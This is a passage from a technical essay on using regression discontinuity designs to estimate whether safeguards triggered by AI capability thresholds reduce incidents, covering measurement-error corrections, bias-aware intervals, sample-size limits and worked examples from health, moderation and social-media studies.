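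To find the probabilities within that range, Pei and Shen assume that the error e = X − Z is independent of the gate score. Let M denote a moment generating function, which encodes a whole distribution and has the useful property that the function for a sum of independent parts is the product of the functions for the parts. With 1 for models with safeguards and 0 for those without,

M(X | 1) = M(Z | 1) M(e) and M(X | 0) = M(Z | 0) M(e).

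Dividing one equation by the other removes the unknown error distribution:

M(X | 1) M(Z | 0) = M(X | 0) M(Z | 1).

The analyst observes both distributions of X, so the only unknowns are the probabilities of each gate score, which solve a set of linear equations that usually has a single solution. The analyst does this separately for models with and without an incident, then uses Bayes' rule to find the chance of an incident at each gate score, and the effect is the jump in that chance at 70.

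For continuous scores, one of their methods uses the tails directly by comparing the two groups of models whose analyst's scores look most wrong. In the first case above, true scores average 71.4 among models that have safeguards despite scoring only 60, and 68.6 among models that lack safeguards despite scoring 90. Both groups are close to the real cutoff, so the difference in their outcomes approximates the effect there. Such models are hard to find, since fewer than two in 100,000 score above 85 and lack safeguards. The method also requires a sharp design and error with thin tails.

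Pei and Shen applied their approach to Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to estimate how many children just under the income limit enrolled and whether enrolment replaced private insurance. Their survey data from the early 1990s contained reported income, which differs from the income officials used. As the theory predicts, coverage did not drop visibly at the limit. After correction, the estimated drop in Medicaid coverage was 15 to 25 percentage points with the whole-number method and 12.5 with a model that assumed normal errors. Neither method gave much evidence that Medicaid replaced private insurance. But on that question, the first method's intervals were wide enough to include nearly every earlier estimate, and the second method was more precise because it assumed the shape of the curves.

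These methods need strong assumptions and a lot of data. When some eligible people do not enrol, the whole-number method also requires the largest possible positive and negative errors to be the same size. In a simulation with 25,000 cases that slightly violated this requirement, with errors from −4 to 3, 95% confidence intervals for the jump in enrolment contained the true value only 56% of the time. A gate on individual requests could supply enough data, but no gate on frontier models could.

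Reruns also break the assumption that the error is independent of the gate score. If the official run and the rerun each have their own noise, models that scored 70 officially average 66 on the rerun, because many of them were lucky on the official run. Their average error is −4, while the average error for models that scored 50 officially is zero. The assumption suits an analyst's score that is the official score plus further error, such as a figure read off a blurry chart. For a rerun, the analyst has to model the noise in both runs.

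### Corrections from other data

The last group of remedies uses separate information about the error. The simplest, *simulation-extrapolation*, requires only the error's SD, which repeat runs can supply. It adds artificial noise to the analyst's scores in several steps, records how the estimate changes, and extends the trend back to zero total noise. Pei and Shen show that it can recover the effect in a sharp design if the error is independent of the gate score. They also cite evidence that the results can change a good deal with the choice of smoothing and with small changes in the assumed SD.

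Richer data allow a more direct correction. Bartalotti, Brummet and Dieterle (2019), in *A Correction for Regression Discontinuity Designs with Group-Specific Mismeasurement*, deal with errors that differ between groups. Suppose the average outcome without the action is a + bz + dz² at gate score z. Among cases without the action that have an observed score of x, the average outcome is then

a + b E[Z | X = x] + d E[Z² | X = x].

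If another dataset shows the average gate score and the average squared gate score for each observed score, the analyst can use these in the regression in place of x and x². The estimates of a, b and d then describe the outcome as a function of the gate score. Repeating these steps for cases with the action gives the second curve, and the effect is the gap between the curves at the cutoff. Each group gets its own averages, so one developer's scores might need to come down by 3 points while another's need no change.

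Bartalotti and colleagues tried this on the border between Minnesota and North Dakota, to estimate how longer unemployment benefits affected unemployment in 2010. The running variable was distance to the border, but the data gave only the centre of the region where each person lived. Nobody was placed on the wrong side of the border, but the uncorrected estimates were still 18 times as large as the corrected ones, because the centre of a region can be much nearer to the border, or much further from it, than the people who live there.

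This correction assumes that the auxiliary data have the same errors as the main data, and that groups have equal average outcomes once the gate score and the action are fixed. The curve must also have roughly the assumed shape, because the analyst cannot tell which cases are truly near the cutoff and so cannot rely on those alone. An alternative by Davezies and Le Barbanchon requires accurate scores only for treated cases and assumes no particular curve. However, according to Bartalotti and colleagues, it works only in fuzzy designs where some cases on each side depart from the rule.

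### Final scores in place of deciding scores

These problems arise in Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, other volunteers rate them, and an algorithm scores each note's helpfulness based on agreement between raters who usually disagree. A note appears publicly when its score passes 0.4. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) asked whether volunteers whose first note appears are more likely to write a second.

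A note's score changes as ratings arrive, so the relevant score is the one at the time of each decision. Reconstructing the score for every moment would have taken several orders of magnitude more computing power than the researchers had, so they used each note's final score and records of whether the note had ever appeared. Fewer than half of the notes with final scores between 0.35 and 0.38 had ever appeared, compared with more than 90% of those between 0.40 and 0.42.

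So there is still a jump here, unlike with continuous error, because the final score is one of the scores on which the algorithm acts, and a note that ends above 0.4 will normally be on display. The researchers therefore used a fuzzy design. They also dropped notes within 0.01 of the cutoff, because the algorithm lets a note that has already appeared fall to 0.39 before removing it. They estimated that the appearance of a first note raises the chance of a second by 9.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.3 to 23.5. In the November 2026 revision, they call any positive effect unclear.

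The interval alone justifies that caution, and using the final score as a substitute adds two more reasons for it. First, a note that ends above 0.4 is still on display, whereas one that appeared and then fell below 0.4 has usually been taken down. If losing a note discourages authors, ending above or below the cutoff affects them even when the note has appeared, and the ratio of jumps no longer isolates the effect of appearing. Second, the analysis treats the final score as a cause of appearing, but appearing may itself change the score if displayed notes attract more readers and therefore more ratings.

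Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues say that scores from the time of the decision would have allowed a sharp design. The platform could provide them by storing the score whenever a note's status changes. An AI developer that overwrites an evaluation result each time it reruns the test creates the same problem for anyone who later studies its deployment gate.

### Estimates of training compute

Outsiders who study a compute threshold seldom know the number that decided the outcome, and their estimates can be well off. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute needed to train the company's models, and that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user Vladimir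 Nesov recalled guessing 3 × 10^26 for the first training of Claude Opus 4.x. After the disclosure, Nesov thought several of those models were probably below 10^26.

Whether such an error matters depends on the cutoff. If a model used 8 × 10^25 operations and outsiders estimate 2.4 × 10^26, both figures are above the EU's threshold of 10^25. With a cutoff of 10^26, which some proposals have used, the estimate would wrongly place the model above the cutoff.

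If every estimate were exactly three times too high, the jump would appear at an estimated 3 × 10^26. An analyst who looked at 10^26 would find no jump, and dividing all estimates by three would fix the problem. If estimates could be up to three times too high but never too low, a doughnut from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 would be enough. If they could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the hole would run from about 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, almost a factor of ten, and few frontier models would remain near it.

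McCandlish's disclosure doesn't contain enough information for a group-specific correction. It gives only an upper limit on the error for most of one company's models, without exact figures an analyst could compare with the estimates, and other companies' errors may differ.

The error may also be related to the outcome. Some developers train more efficiently and get more capability from the same compute. An outsider who infers compute from a model's capability will overestimate it for those developers. Among models with equal true compute, the more capable ones would then have higher estimates, and they may also cause more incidents. This would violate the assumption behind most of the corrections that the error is unrelated to outcomes once the deciding score is fixed.

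The developer's records do contain the true figure, however, and the records of the companies that supply its computers contain part of it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists as an advantage of such rules that compute providers could verify the amount without disclosing proprietary details. A regulator able to verify it could give researchers the deciding number, or at least confirm which side of the threshold each model is on. If the regulator confirmed only the side, researchers would still lack accurate distances from the cutoff, and the border study shows how much wrong distances can distort an estimate.

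## Estimating the jump

Even with the deciding score, an analyst has few cases very near the cutoff. The jump is the gap between two average outcomes at the cutoff, so the analyst has to extend a curve to that score from each side. The estimate depends on the shape of the curves and on how far from the cutoff the included cases extend.

### A line on each side

The analyst first sorts the scores into narrow bins, none of which straddles the cutoff, and plots the average outcome in each. A second plot, of the share of cases in each bin that got the action, shows whether the design is sharp or fuzzy.

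Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a model with true score u causes 15 + 0.4(u − 70) incidents per million sessions without safeguards, and that safeguards have their usual effect of −4 − 0.3(u − 70). With evenly spread scores, bins five points wide would have these averages:

| Gate score | 60 to 65 | 65 to 70 | 70 to 75 | 75 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million sessions | 11.0 | 12.6 | 10.8 | 11.2 |

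Comparing all models within ten points of the cutoff gives 11.0 − 11.8 = −0.8, which understates the effect because incidents rise with the score. A line through the two averages below the cutoff reaches 13.4 at a score of 70, and a line through the two above it reaches 10.6, so the effect is 10.6 − 13.4 = −2.8.

*Local linear regression* does the same with individual cases. The analyst chooses a bandwidth h, sets aside every case more than h from the cutoff c, and fits

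Y = a + τD + b(Z − c) + dD(Z − c) + error

by least squares, where D is 1 at or above the cutoff and 0 below it. The estimate of τ is the jump. The last term lets the two lines have different slopes. Many analysts also give each case a triangular weight, 1 − |Z − c|/h, so that cases near the cutoff count most.

Some older studies instead fitted one complex curve, such as a fourth-degree polynomial, to all the data. Kolesár and Rothe (2016) warn in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable* that this often gives very large weights to cases far from the cutoff. A model that scored 20 could then affect the estimate at 70 more than one that scored 68.

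A wider bandwidth includes more cases, which makes the estimate less variable. But it also means fitting a straight line over a wider range of scores, which can bias the estimate if the true relationship is curved.

### An interval that allows for curvature

If the true curve bends, the fitted lines miss it at the cutoff, and adding cases within the same bandwidth does not help. The ordinary 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, ignores this bias. Dong and Kolesár recommend a *bias-aware* interval, which has the form

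estimate ± cv(B/se) × se.

Here se is the standard error, B is the largest bias the curve could cause, and cv(t) is the 95th percentile of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean t and SD 1. When B is zero, cv is 1.96 and the interval is the usual 95% confidence interval.

To find B, the analyst sets a limit M on how sharply the curve bends on each side, as measured by its second derivative. In the worst case, the curve bends as much as M allows, in opposite directions on the two sides. With evenly spread scores and equal weights, B = Mh²/6.

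Few people have intuitions about second derivatives, so Kolesár and Rothe translate the bound M into a maximum distance from a straight line. Over a stretch of length L, the curve can depart from the straight line between its end points by at most ML²/8. An analyst who believes that incidents depart from a straight line by at most 0.3 over any ten points should therefore set M = 8 × 0.3/100 = 0.024.

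Suppose 800 models are spread evenly over the ten points on each side of the cutoff, and outcomes have an SD of 10 among models with the same score. The standard error of the estimated jump is then 1. If the estimate is −2.8, the interval depends on the assumed curvature as follows.

| Largest departure from a line over ten points | B | cv | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.96 | −4.8 to −0.8 |
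| 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.11 | −4.9 to −0.7 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 2.65 | −5.4 to −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.64 | −6.4 to 0.8 |

Halving the bandwidth would leave 400 models on each side, raise the standard error to 1.4 and cut B to a quarter of its value. If the curve can depart from a line by up to 1.5, the interval narrows and runs from −5.7 to 0.1. If it can depart by at most 0.75, the interval widens slightly and runs from −5.6 to 0.0. The analyst may pick the bandwidth that gives the shortest interval. Kolesár and Rothe show that this does not invalidate the interval, because its length depends on the outcomes only through their estimated variance.

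The weak point is the choice of M, the limit on how sharply the curve can bend. An analyst can learn from the data that M is too small but not that it is large enough, so choosing it takes some knowledge of the subject. Noise in the gate score also limits the bend, and estimators built on the noise use this. *Bias-Aware Inference in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Noack and Rothe, 2019) advises reporting results for a range of plausible limits. It also answers the complaint that M is arbitrary by pointing out that anyone who trusts an ordinary confidence interval has already assumed that the curve is close to a straight line, without stating how close.

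When the ordinary interval is correct, the bias-aware interval is unnecessarily wide. It was about 14% wider than the ordinary one in a simulated design from *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026). A popular alternative, *robust bias correction*, estimates the bias from the data, subtracts it and widens the interval to reflect the uncertainty of the correction. Its formal justification requires a continuous score, which evaluations often lack.

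### Scores that come in steps

A test with 84 equally weighted questions can produce only 85 different scores, spaced 1.2 points apart, and none falls exactly on the cutoff of 70. The safeguards apply to a model with 59 correct answers, which scores 70.2, but not to one with 58, which scores 69.0. Within ten points of the cutoff, eight scores are possible below it and nine above.

Even unlimited data would not reveal the curve between 69.0 and 70.2, so the estimated jump at 70 depends slightly on how the analyst fills the gap. With M = 0.06, which allows a departure of 0.75 over ten points, lines through the two nearest scores on each side would misestimate the jump by at most 0.07 incidents, which is negligible. With 20 questions, the steps are five points wide and the possible error grows to 1.5 incidents, more than half the effect. The bias-aware interval needs no adjustment for the steps,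 because its B already accounts for where the cases lie.

For stepped scores, economists used to follow Lee and Card's suggestion to compute standard errors that treat all cases with the same score as one cluster, hoping this would account for any misfit of the line. Kolesár and Rothe tested this practice on the wages of 170,693 American men, using an imaginary treatment that starts at age 40 and has no effect. They drew many samples of men within five years of 40 and fitted a quadratic curve on each side of that age. The clustered 95% intervals contained the true effect of zero only about 60% of the time, compared with 93% to 96% for ordinary robust intervals.

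Clustering fails here because standard errors are usually too small when there are only a few clusters. It also doesn't fix the problem when the fitted line is badly wrong. When Kolesár and Rothe fitted straight lines to data on men aged 16 to 64, in samples of 10,000, the clustered confidence intervals contained zero in 0.6% of samples and the ordinary ones almost never did.

The choice between ordinary and clustered standard errors has affected published conclusions. Oreopoulos estimated how raising Britain's school-leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1947 changed earnings. Kolesár and Rothe found that, in the study's original specification, the ordinary standard error was twice the clustered one, and only the clustered confidence interval excluded zero.

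### When people override the gate

Suppose a committee can overrule the gate in either direction, which makes the design fuzzy. Crossing 70 raises the share of models with safeguards from 20% to 70% and lowers incidents by 1.4 per million sessions. The estimated effect for compliers is −1.4/0.5 = −2.8 incidents per million sessions. The analyst fits both jumps with the same bandwidth and weights.

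Deleting the overridden models and treating the rest as a sharp design can bias the estimate, because the committee had reasons for its choices. Suppose the safeguards do nothing, and half the models at the cutoff cause 8 incidents each while the other half cause 18. If the committee recognises the safer half and waives their safeguards, deleting the waived models leaves an average of 18 incidents above the cutoff and 13 below, so the useless safeguards appear to add 5 incidents. The developer should therefore log the deciding score, the action the rule called for, and the action the committee chose.

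The ratio also needs its own interval, because dividing by an uncertain number can produce erratic results. Noack and Rothe's method tests candidate effects one at a time, subtracting each candidate t from the outcome of every model that has safeguards. If t is the true effect for compliers, the adjusted outcomes have no jump at the cutoff. The interval consists of every t for which the bias-aware interval for the adjusted jump includes zero. The curvature limit for the adjusted outcomes is M_Y + |t|M_D, where M_Y is the limit for the original outcome curve and M_D is the limit for the curve showing the probability of safeguards.

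For example, if the jumps of −1.4 and 0.5 have independent errors with standard errors of 0.5 and 0.05, and there is no curvature, the interval runs from −5.0 to −0.8. If the data are consistent with no change in the chance of safeguards at the cutoff, the interval may be unbounded, which is correct because such a gate provides no usable comparison.

### Gates with several evaluations

Suppose safeguards apply if either a biology score or a cyber score reaches 70. A model with a cyber score of 85 gets them regardless of its biology score, so it can't help estimate the effect of crossing the biology cutoff. The analyst can drop every model with a cyber score of 70 or more and compare the remaining models around a biology score of 70, where the design is sharp. If the rule required both scores to reach 70, the analyst would instead keep only models with cyber scores of at least 70.

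Unlike deleting overrides, this exclusion uses a score that existed before the action, and it removes models on both sides of the biology cutoff. *Effect Identification and Unit Categorization in the Multi-Score Regression Discontinuity Design* (Schwarz, Schacht and colleagues, 2025) works out when such exclusions are valid for rules that combine cutoffs with "and" and "or". The paper applies the results to an LED factory, where several quality measurements determine what happens to a batch.

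The analyst can also merge the scores into a single running variable by using the one that decides, which is the higher score under the "either" rule and the lower score under the "both" rule. Merging keeps more models in the analysis, which helps when there are few. But the jump then averages the effects on models near the biology cutoff and models near the cyber cutoff. These effects may differ, since safeguards against misuse in biology may do little about cyber attacks. A developer considering moving only one cutoff needs the separate estimate for that cutoff.

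As with any gate, all the scores must predate the action. Some hospitals use AI to update a patient's risk score throughout the stay and alert staff when it crosses a threshold. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) describes an evaluation of such an alert that used each patient's highest score of the stay as the running variable but acknowledged that the alert could affect later scores.

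### When the test or the cutoff changes

Developers revise their gates, and there may never be enough cases under a single version. If the cutoff moves from 70 to 75, the analyst can measure each model's distance from the cutoff in force at the time and pool the two periods. Each period should have its own pair of lines. If the test itself has changed, each version of the test also needs its own bandwidth, since a point on the new test may not equal a point on the old one.

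As with pooled populations, the pooled jump is a weighted average of different effects. In the running example, models that score 75 have true scores averaging 70, so the jump at a cutoff of 75 is −4.0, compared with −2.8 at a cutoff of 70. Pooling across companies adds another problem because their actions differ as well as their thresholds.

Pooling becomes harder if the developer revises the gate in response to earlier results, since the treatment of one model then depends on what happened to others. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution for hospitals that keep updating a risk model and its threshold. The method calculates the score each patient would have received under every version used so far, relative to that version's threshold. It then models the outcome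 as a function of all these scores, separately for treated and untreated patients, and averages the predictions over patients whose score under the current version is close to the threshold.

In one simulation, a clinic could refer only 30% of patients to a prevention programme and adjusted its threshold after every 100 patients to stay within that limit. The threshold rose from a 10% predicted risk to about 18%. At the final threshold, the method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.3 to 28.8. The true figure was 24.7. In a simulated trial of a cholesterol drug, the estimate was −2.0 mg/dL, and the true value of −1.7 was well inside its interval. These tests used 3,000 patients and outcomes that the researchers generated.

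An AI developer could easily rescore its old models by regrading their stored answers if a revision affected only the grading. New questions would require running the old models again, so the developer would have to keep those models and the software that ran the original tests.

### Facebook's comment classifiers

Gates on individual pieces of content produce enough cases for these methods to work. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studies a classifier that scores Facebook comments from 0 to 1 for violence and incitement. Above one cutoff, Facebook hides the comment from viewers who keep the default settings. Above a higher cutoff, it deletes the comment, warns the commenter, and suspends repeat offenders from posting for a day. Cheng worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, and the researchers had the scores that triggered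 these actions.

The data covered 412 million public comments in English that adult American users made on 1.5 million posts between June and August 2022. The researchers found the first comment in each thread, and the first by each user, that scored within 0.05 of a cutoff. They then counted later comments and later interventions (comments that Facebook hid or deleted). The design was fuzzy because user reports can get a comment below the cutoff deleted, and other systems can keep one above it from being deleted. They fitted lines with triangular weights and divided the jump in each outcome at the cutoff by the jump in the probability of intervention.

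The table gives the main effects of deletion, with 95% intervals.

| Group | Later comments | Later interventions | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | 190,885 |
| The same, without the original author's comments | −7.4 (−13.4 to −1.4) | −0.88 (−1.53 to −0.22) | 200,655 |
| Longer threads | 43 (−83 to 169) | 2.3 (−3.0 to 7.6) | 49,645 |
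| First offenders, 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | 162,149 |
| First offenders, 28 days | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | 60,175 |
| Repeat offenders, 7 days | −3.4 (−8.4 to 1.6) | −0.11 (−0.19 to −0.03) | 29,825 |
| Repeat offenders, 28 days | −9.8 (−42.0 to 22.3) | −0.28 (−0.48 to −0.07) | 18,468 |

First offenders just below the deletion cutoff later wrote 13 comments and received 0.23 interventions on average. Relative to those averages, deletion cut commenting by about a third and interventions by about half. In short threads, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people, which suggests that it kept some conversations from getting worse.

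Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deters users from breaking rules for longer than it deters them from commenting. The evidence that the effect on rule-breaking lasts is better than the evidence that the effect on commenting fades. After 28 days the estimated effect on comments was small, but its interval still included a drop twice as large as the first week's.

Hiding a comment had no significant effect on any outcome. For first offenders, the interval for interventions in the following week was −0.011 to 0.026 (723,278 users), which excludes an effect close to that of deletion. The null result for deletion in longer threads is much weaker evidence of no effect, because it is compatible with a large change in either direction.

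The checks were reassuring. Neither outcomes from before the comment nor the number of comments at each score jumped at the cutoffs, and small changes in bandwidth made little difference. The researchers chose the bandwidth that minimises the expected squared error. This leaves some bias from curvature, and they do not describe adjusting their intervals for it. They also point out that comments just below the deletion cutoff are usually hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding and may understate the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing.

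Wikipedia has a similar but milder gate. Its software flags edits that a machine-learning system rates as probably damaging, and volunteers decide what to do about them. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, used the flagging thresholds in 23 language editions and found that volunteers reverted flagged edits more often. The increase was especially large for established editors, whose edits attract less suspicion without a flag.

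### How many cases a gate needs

In a randomised comparison with n cases in each group, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect δ at the usual 5% level is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²,

where σ is the SD of the outcome. With σ = 10 and δ = 2.8, n is 200.

Regression discontinuity needs more cases than a comparison of group averages because it estimates the height of a line at its end, where the line is least certain. If scores are evenly spread, that height has four times the variance of a group average, so the analyst needs 800 cases a side. More generally, the sample must be 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large, where ρ is the correlation between the score and the action. Schochet's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), a report for the US education department's Institute of Education Sciences, gives a factor of 4 for evenly spread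 scores and 2.75 for normally distributed ones when the cutoff is in the middle.

Those factors assume that the lines are straight over the whole range of scores and that the analyst uses every case. Deke and Dragoset's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* used data from four education studies and found factors of 9 to 17, mainly because analysts discard cases outside the bandwidth. In the example, that means 1,800 to 3,400 cases on each side.

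Overrides raise the number of cases needed again. If crossing the cutoff changes the chance of safeguards by only 50 percentage points, the jump to detect falls from 2.8 to 1.4, and the cases needed on each side rise from 800 to 3,200. The economist David McKenzie combines these factors in the World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*. In his example, a fuzzy design needs 6,568 businesses to match an experiment with 264.

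The total number of cases can be misleading, because the precision of the estimated jump depends mostly on the cases near the cutoff. Swartzentruber and Kaizar (2022), in *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs*, propose a measure of study size that accounts for this. In the running example, only 33 of every 1,000 models score between 70 and 80, and 149 score between 60 and 70. A developer would have to evaluate about 12,000 models to detect the jump of −2.8 with lines fitted within ten points of the cutoff, even with no overrides and no curvature.

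Researchers often use too few cases. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) examines 64 analyses in political science and finds that only 22% had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SDs. The effect in the running example is 0.28 SDs.

Cattaneo and Titiunik advise researchers who have finished a study to calculate the smallest effect it could reliably have detected, because power calculations based on the observed effect are often unreliable. With evenly spread scores and an SD of 10, this effect is about 79/√n incidents for n models on each side of the cutoff. Models at the cutoff cause 13.4 incidents without safeguards, so reliably detecting the effect of safeguards that prevented all of them would still require about 35 models on each side. *Power calculations for regression-discontinuity designs* (Cattaneo, Titiunik and Vazquez-Bare,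 2019) provides software for planning studies that use robust bias correction.

The best way to reduce these numbers is to explain more of the variation in outcomes. Schochet stresses using measurements of the outcome from before the action. For a model, a developer might use incidents during internal testing or the previous version's incident rate. If such data explained half the variance, half as many models would be enough.

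### Three or five models a side

No frontier model developer comes close to these numbers. According to LobsterBlog's *The Threshold Was the Mirror* (2026), Astra was the first OpenAI model to trigger the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI has only one case above it. Some proposed thresholds would limit the number of cases by design. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues suggest a threshold based on comparing a company's successive frontier models. A company would cross it if capabilities improved at five times the baseline rate for at least three months, which allows at most four separate measurements a year.

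If the whole industry produced 50 models a year with scores distributed as in the running example, about seven would land in the ten points below the cutoff and fewer than two in the ten points above. At that rate, collecting 12,000 models would take 240 years. A brief search of preprints and the web in December 2026 turned up no regression discontinuity study of a gate on model release. The closest match was the work on hospital alerts.

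Incident rates differ between models for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. Data on millions of sessions make the estimate of each model's rate more precise, but only more models can average out those differences.

With so few cases, an analyst can use an exact test instead of fitting lines. Cattaneo, Titiunik and Vazquez-Bare (2017), in *Comparing Inference Approaches for RD Designs*, describe the underlying idea of treating the few cases nearest the cutoff as if a lottery had placed them above or below it. Suppose the three models just above the cutoff cause 4, 6 and 9 incidents per million sessions, and the three just below cause 12, 15 and 21. If safeguards had no effect on any model, each of the 20 ways to split these six rates into two groups of three would have been equally likely. One split gives a drop this large and one gives an equally large rise, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10.

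That is the lowest value possible with three models a side, so no outcome can reach the usual 5% level unless the analyst committed in advance to looking only for a reduction. With five a side there are 252 divisions, and complete separation gives p = 0.008. A test on five a side can therefore detect a very large effect, but an effect of 2.8 incidents would produce a significant result only about 7% of the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the safeguards would have to prevent about 20 incidents, which is more than these models cause. A result that is not significant is therefore almost no evidence that the safeguards fail.

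The lottery assumption is also doubtful, because the five nearest models on each side may be several points from the cutoff. If their scores average 65 below the cutoff and 75 above it in the running example, the expected difference in incidents is −0.8, the same as when comparing averages without fitting lines. Fitting lines would remove this bias, but with five evenly spread models on each side, the estimated jump would have a standard error of about 13 incidents, roughly the number that a model at the cutoff causes without safeguards.

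## Using score noise as random assignment

Fitting lines on each side of a cutoff treats the gate score as a fixed number, but part of it is chance. Suppose two models both have a true score of 68, but one scores 64 on its official run and the other scores 73. Only the model that scored 73 gets safeguards, so chance alone decided which model got them, as random assignment would in an experiment. *Noise-induced randomization*, which Eckles and colleagues first circulated in 2020 and published in Biometrika in 2025, uses this chance variation to estimate effects. It can use models several points from the cutoff, which helps when few models score close to it.

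### Balancing true scores

Models above the cutoff are mostly stronger than models below it, so a plain comparison mixes the effect of the safeguards with a difference in ability. The method weights the models so that both sides have the same distribution of true scores, even though the analyst does not know any model's true score.

This method requires three assumptions: the design is sharp, the noise is exogenous, and the analyst knows the noise distribution, meaning the density p(z | u) of gate scores z for every true score u. The analyst need not know how true scores are distributed or assume a functional form for outcomes.

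The analyst chooses a weight γ₊(z) for each score at or above the cutoff and a weight γ₋(z) for each score below it, then compares the weighted averages:

estimate = Σ γ₊(Zᵢ)Yᵢ / Σ γ₊(Zᵢ) − Σ γ₋(Zᵢ)Yᵢ / Σ γ₋(Zᵢ).

To see what this estimates, take all the models with true score u. On some runs such a model lands above the cutoff and gets the weight γ₊(z), and on the others it gets no weight in the upper average. Over many runs, its average weight is

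h₊(u) = ∫_{z ≥ c} γ₊(z) p(z | u) dz.

The average weight below the cutoff, h₋(u), is the same integral with γ₋ over scores below c. Because the noise is exogenous, models with true score u contribute h₊(u)[α₀(u) + τ(u)] to the upper average and h₋(u)α₀(u) to the lower one. If the weights are scaled so that h₊ and h₋ each average 1 across all models, then with enough data the estimate approaches

∫ h₊(u) τ(u) g(u) du + ∫ [h₊(u) − h₋(u)] α₀(u) g(u) du.

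The first integral is a weighted average of the effects. The second is the *confounding bias*, which arises when a true score gets more weight on one side of the cutoff than on the other. It is zero if h₊ and h₋ are equal.

In the running example, if the analyst gives equal weight to every model within ten points of 70, a model with a true score of 60 counts about 5 times as much below the cutoff as above it. A model with a true score of 74 counts about 14 times as much above as below. If incidents without safeguards are 15 + 0.4(u − 70), as before, the average effect on the models above the cutoff is −3.6 and the confounding bias is +3.0. The comparison therefore gives −0.6, which misses most of the benefit.

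Better weights take into account that the mix of true scores varies with the observed score. A weak model that reaches the cutoff of 70 usually does so by a small margin, so weak models are more common just above 70 than near 80. Putting more weight on scores close to the cutoff makes the mix of true scores above it more similar to the mix below it, but the estimate then depends on fewer models, which increases its variance.

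Eckles and colleagues find the compromise with a computer. For n cases, their program chooses the weights that minimise

(1/n)[average of γ₋² + average of γ₊²] + (t₁ + t₂)².

The first part is a proxy for the variance. The number t₁ is the largest gap between h₊(u) and h₋(u) at any true score u, so it bounds the confounding bias. If the analyst wants the effect for a particular group, such as models with a true score of exactly 70, t₂ also matters. It equals M times the largest gap between the weights the estimate gives to true scores and the weights the target requires, where M bounds how far effects can differ from a common value.

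Some bias usually remains. The program therefore searches for the worst bias among all distributions of true scores that fit the observed gate scores, and widens the confidence interval to allow for it, as in the bias-aware intervals for fitted lines. This requires an outcome with known limits, because the worst case depends on how much outcomes can vary with the true score. Incidents per million sessions have no natural maximum, so a developer could instead record whether a model caused any serious incident within 90 days, which is always 0 or 1.

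If a test has a fixed number of questions and each answer is right with probability u, the score can take only a limited set of values, and no choice of weights makes h₊ and h₋ exactly equal. The interval then never shrinks to a point, however many cases there are. Eckles and colleagues simulated such tests with a true effect of zero and outcomes of 0 or 1. With 100 questions and 1,000 cases, the average 95% interval was the estimate plus or minus 0.30 for their method and 0.35 for robust bias correction. With 10,000 cases, the margins were 0.09 and 0.11. With 200 questions, and so less noise, robust bias correction gave slightly shorter intervals. Their method therefore tends to help most on fairly short tests. But even with 10 questions, the best length in the simulation, the margin was 0.22 with 1,000 cases.

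### Staying in HIV care

The main application is *Treatment eligibility and retention in clinical HIV care* (Bor, Fox and colleagues, 2017), which studied 11,306 patients who entered a public HIV programme in South Africa in 2011 and 2012. National guidelines made patients eligible for immediate drug treatment if they had fewer than 350 CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, per microlitre of blood. Patients above that level had to return every six months for another count, and many never did. The outcome was whether a patient was still in care about a year later.

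Bor and colleagues fitted lines on each side of 350 and estimated that eligibility raised retention from 32% to 50%, a difference of 18 percentage points (95% interval 11 to 23). The effect of eligibility differs from the effect of treatment because some eligible patients never started treatment and some patients above the cutoff started because they were already ill. The count therefore determined treatment for only about a quarter of patients near the cutoff. Among these patients, called compliers, treatment raised retention by an estimated 70 percentage points.

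A CD4 count varies with the blood sample and the instrument. Bor and colleagues gave this variation as a reason to trust the comparison at 350, but their estimate did not use it. Eckles and colleagues used it in their estimate, taking the size of the noise from a separate study that measured 553 people twice in the same laboratory. The difference between two readings of one person has √2 times the SD of a single reading, so dividing the SD of the differences by √2 gives the SD of the noise, which was 0.19 on a logarithmic scale. A person with a true count of 350 would therefore get a reading between about 290 and 420 two times out of three.

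The table gives the estimated effect of eligibility on the share of patients retained.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-induced randomization | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Local linear regression, 2020 draft | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Robust bias correction, 2024 version | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.25 |
| Weights based on a curvature limit, 2024 version | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.23 |

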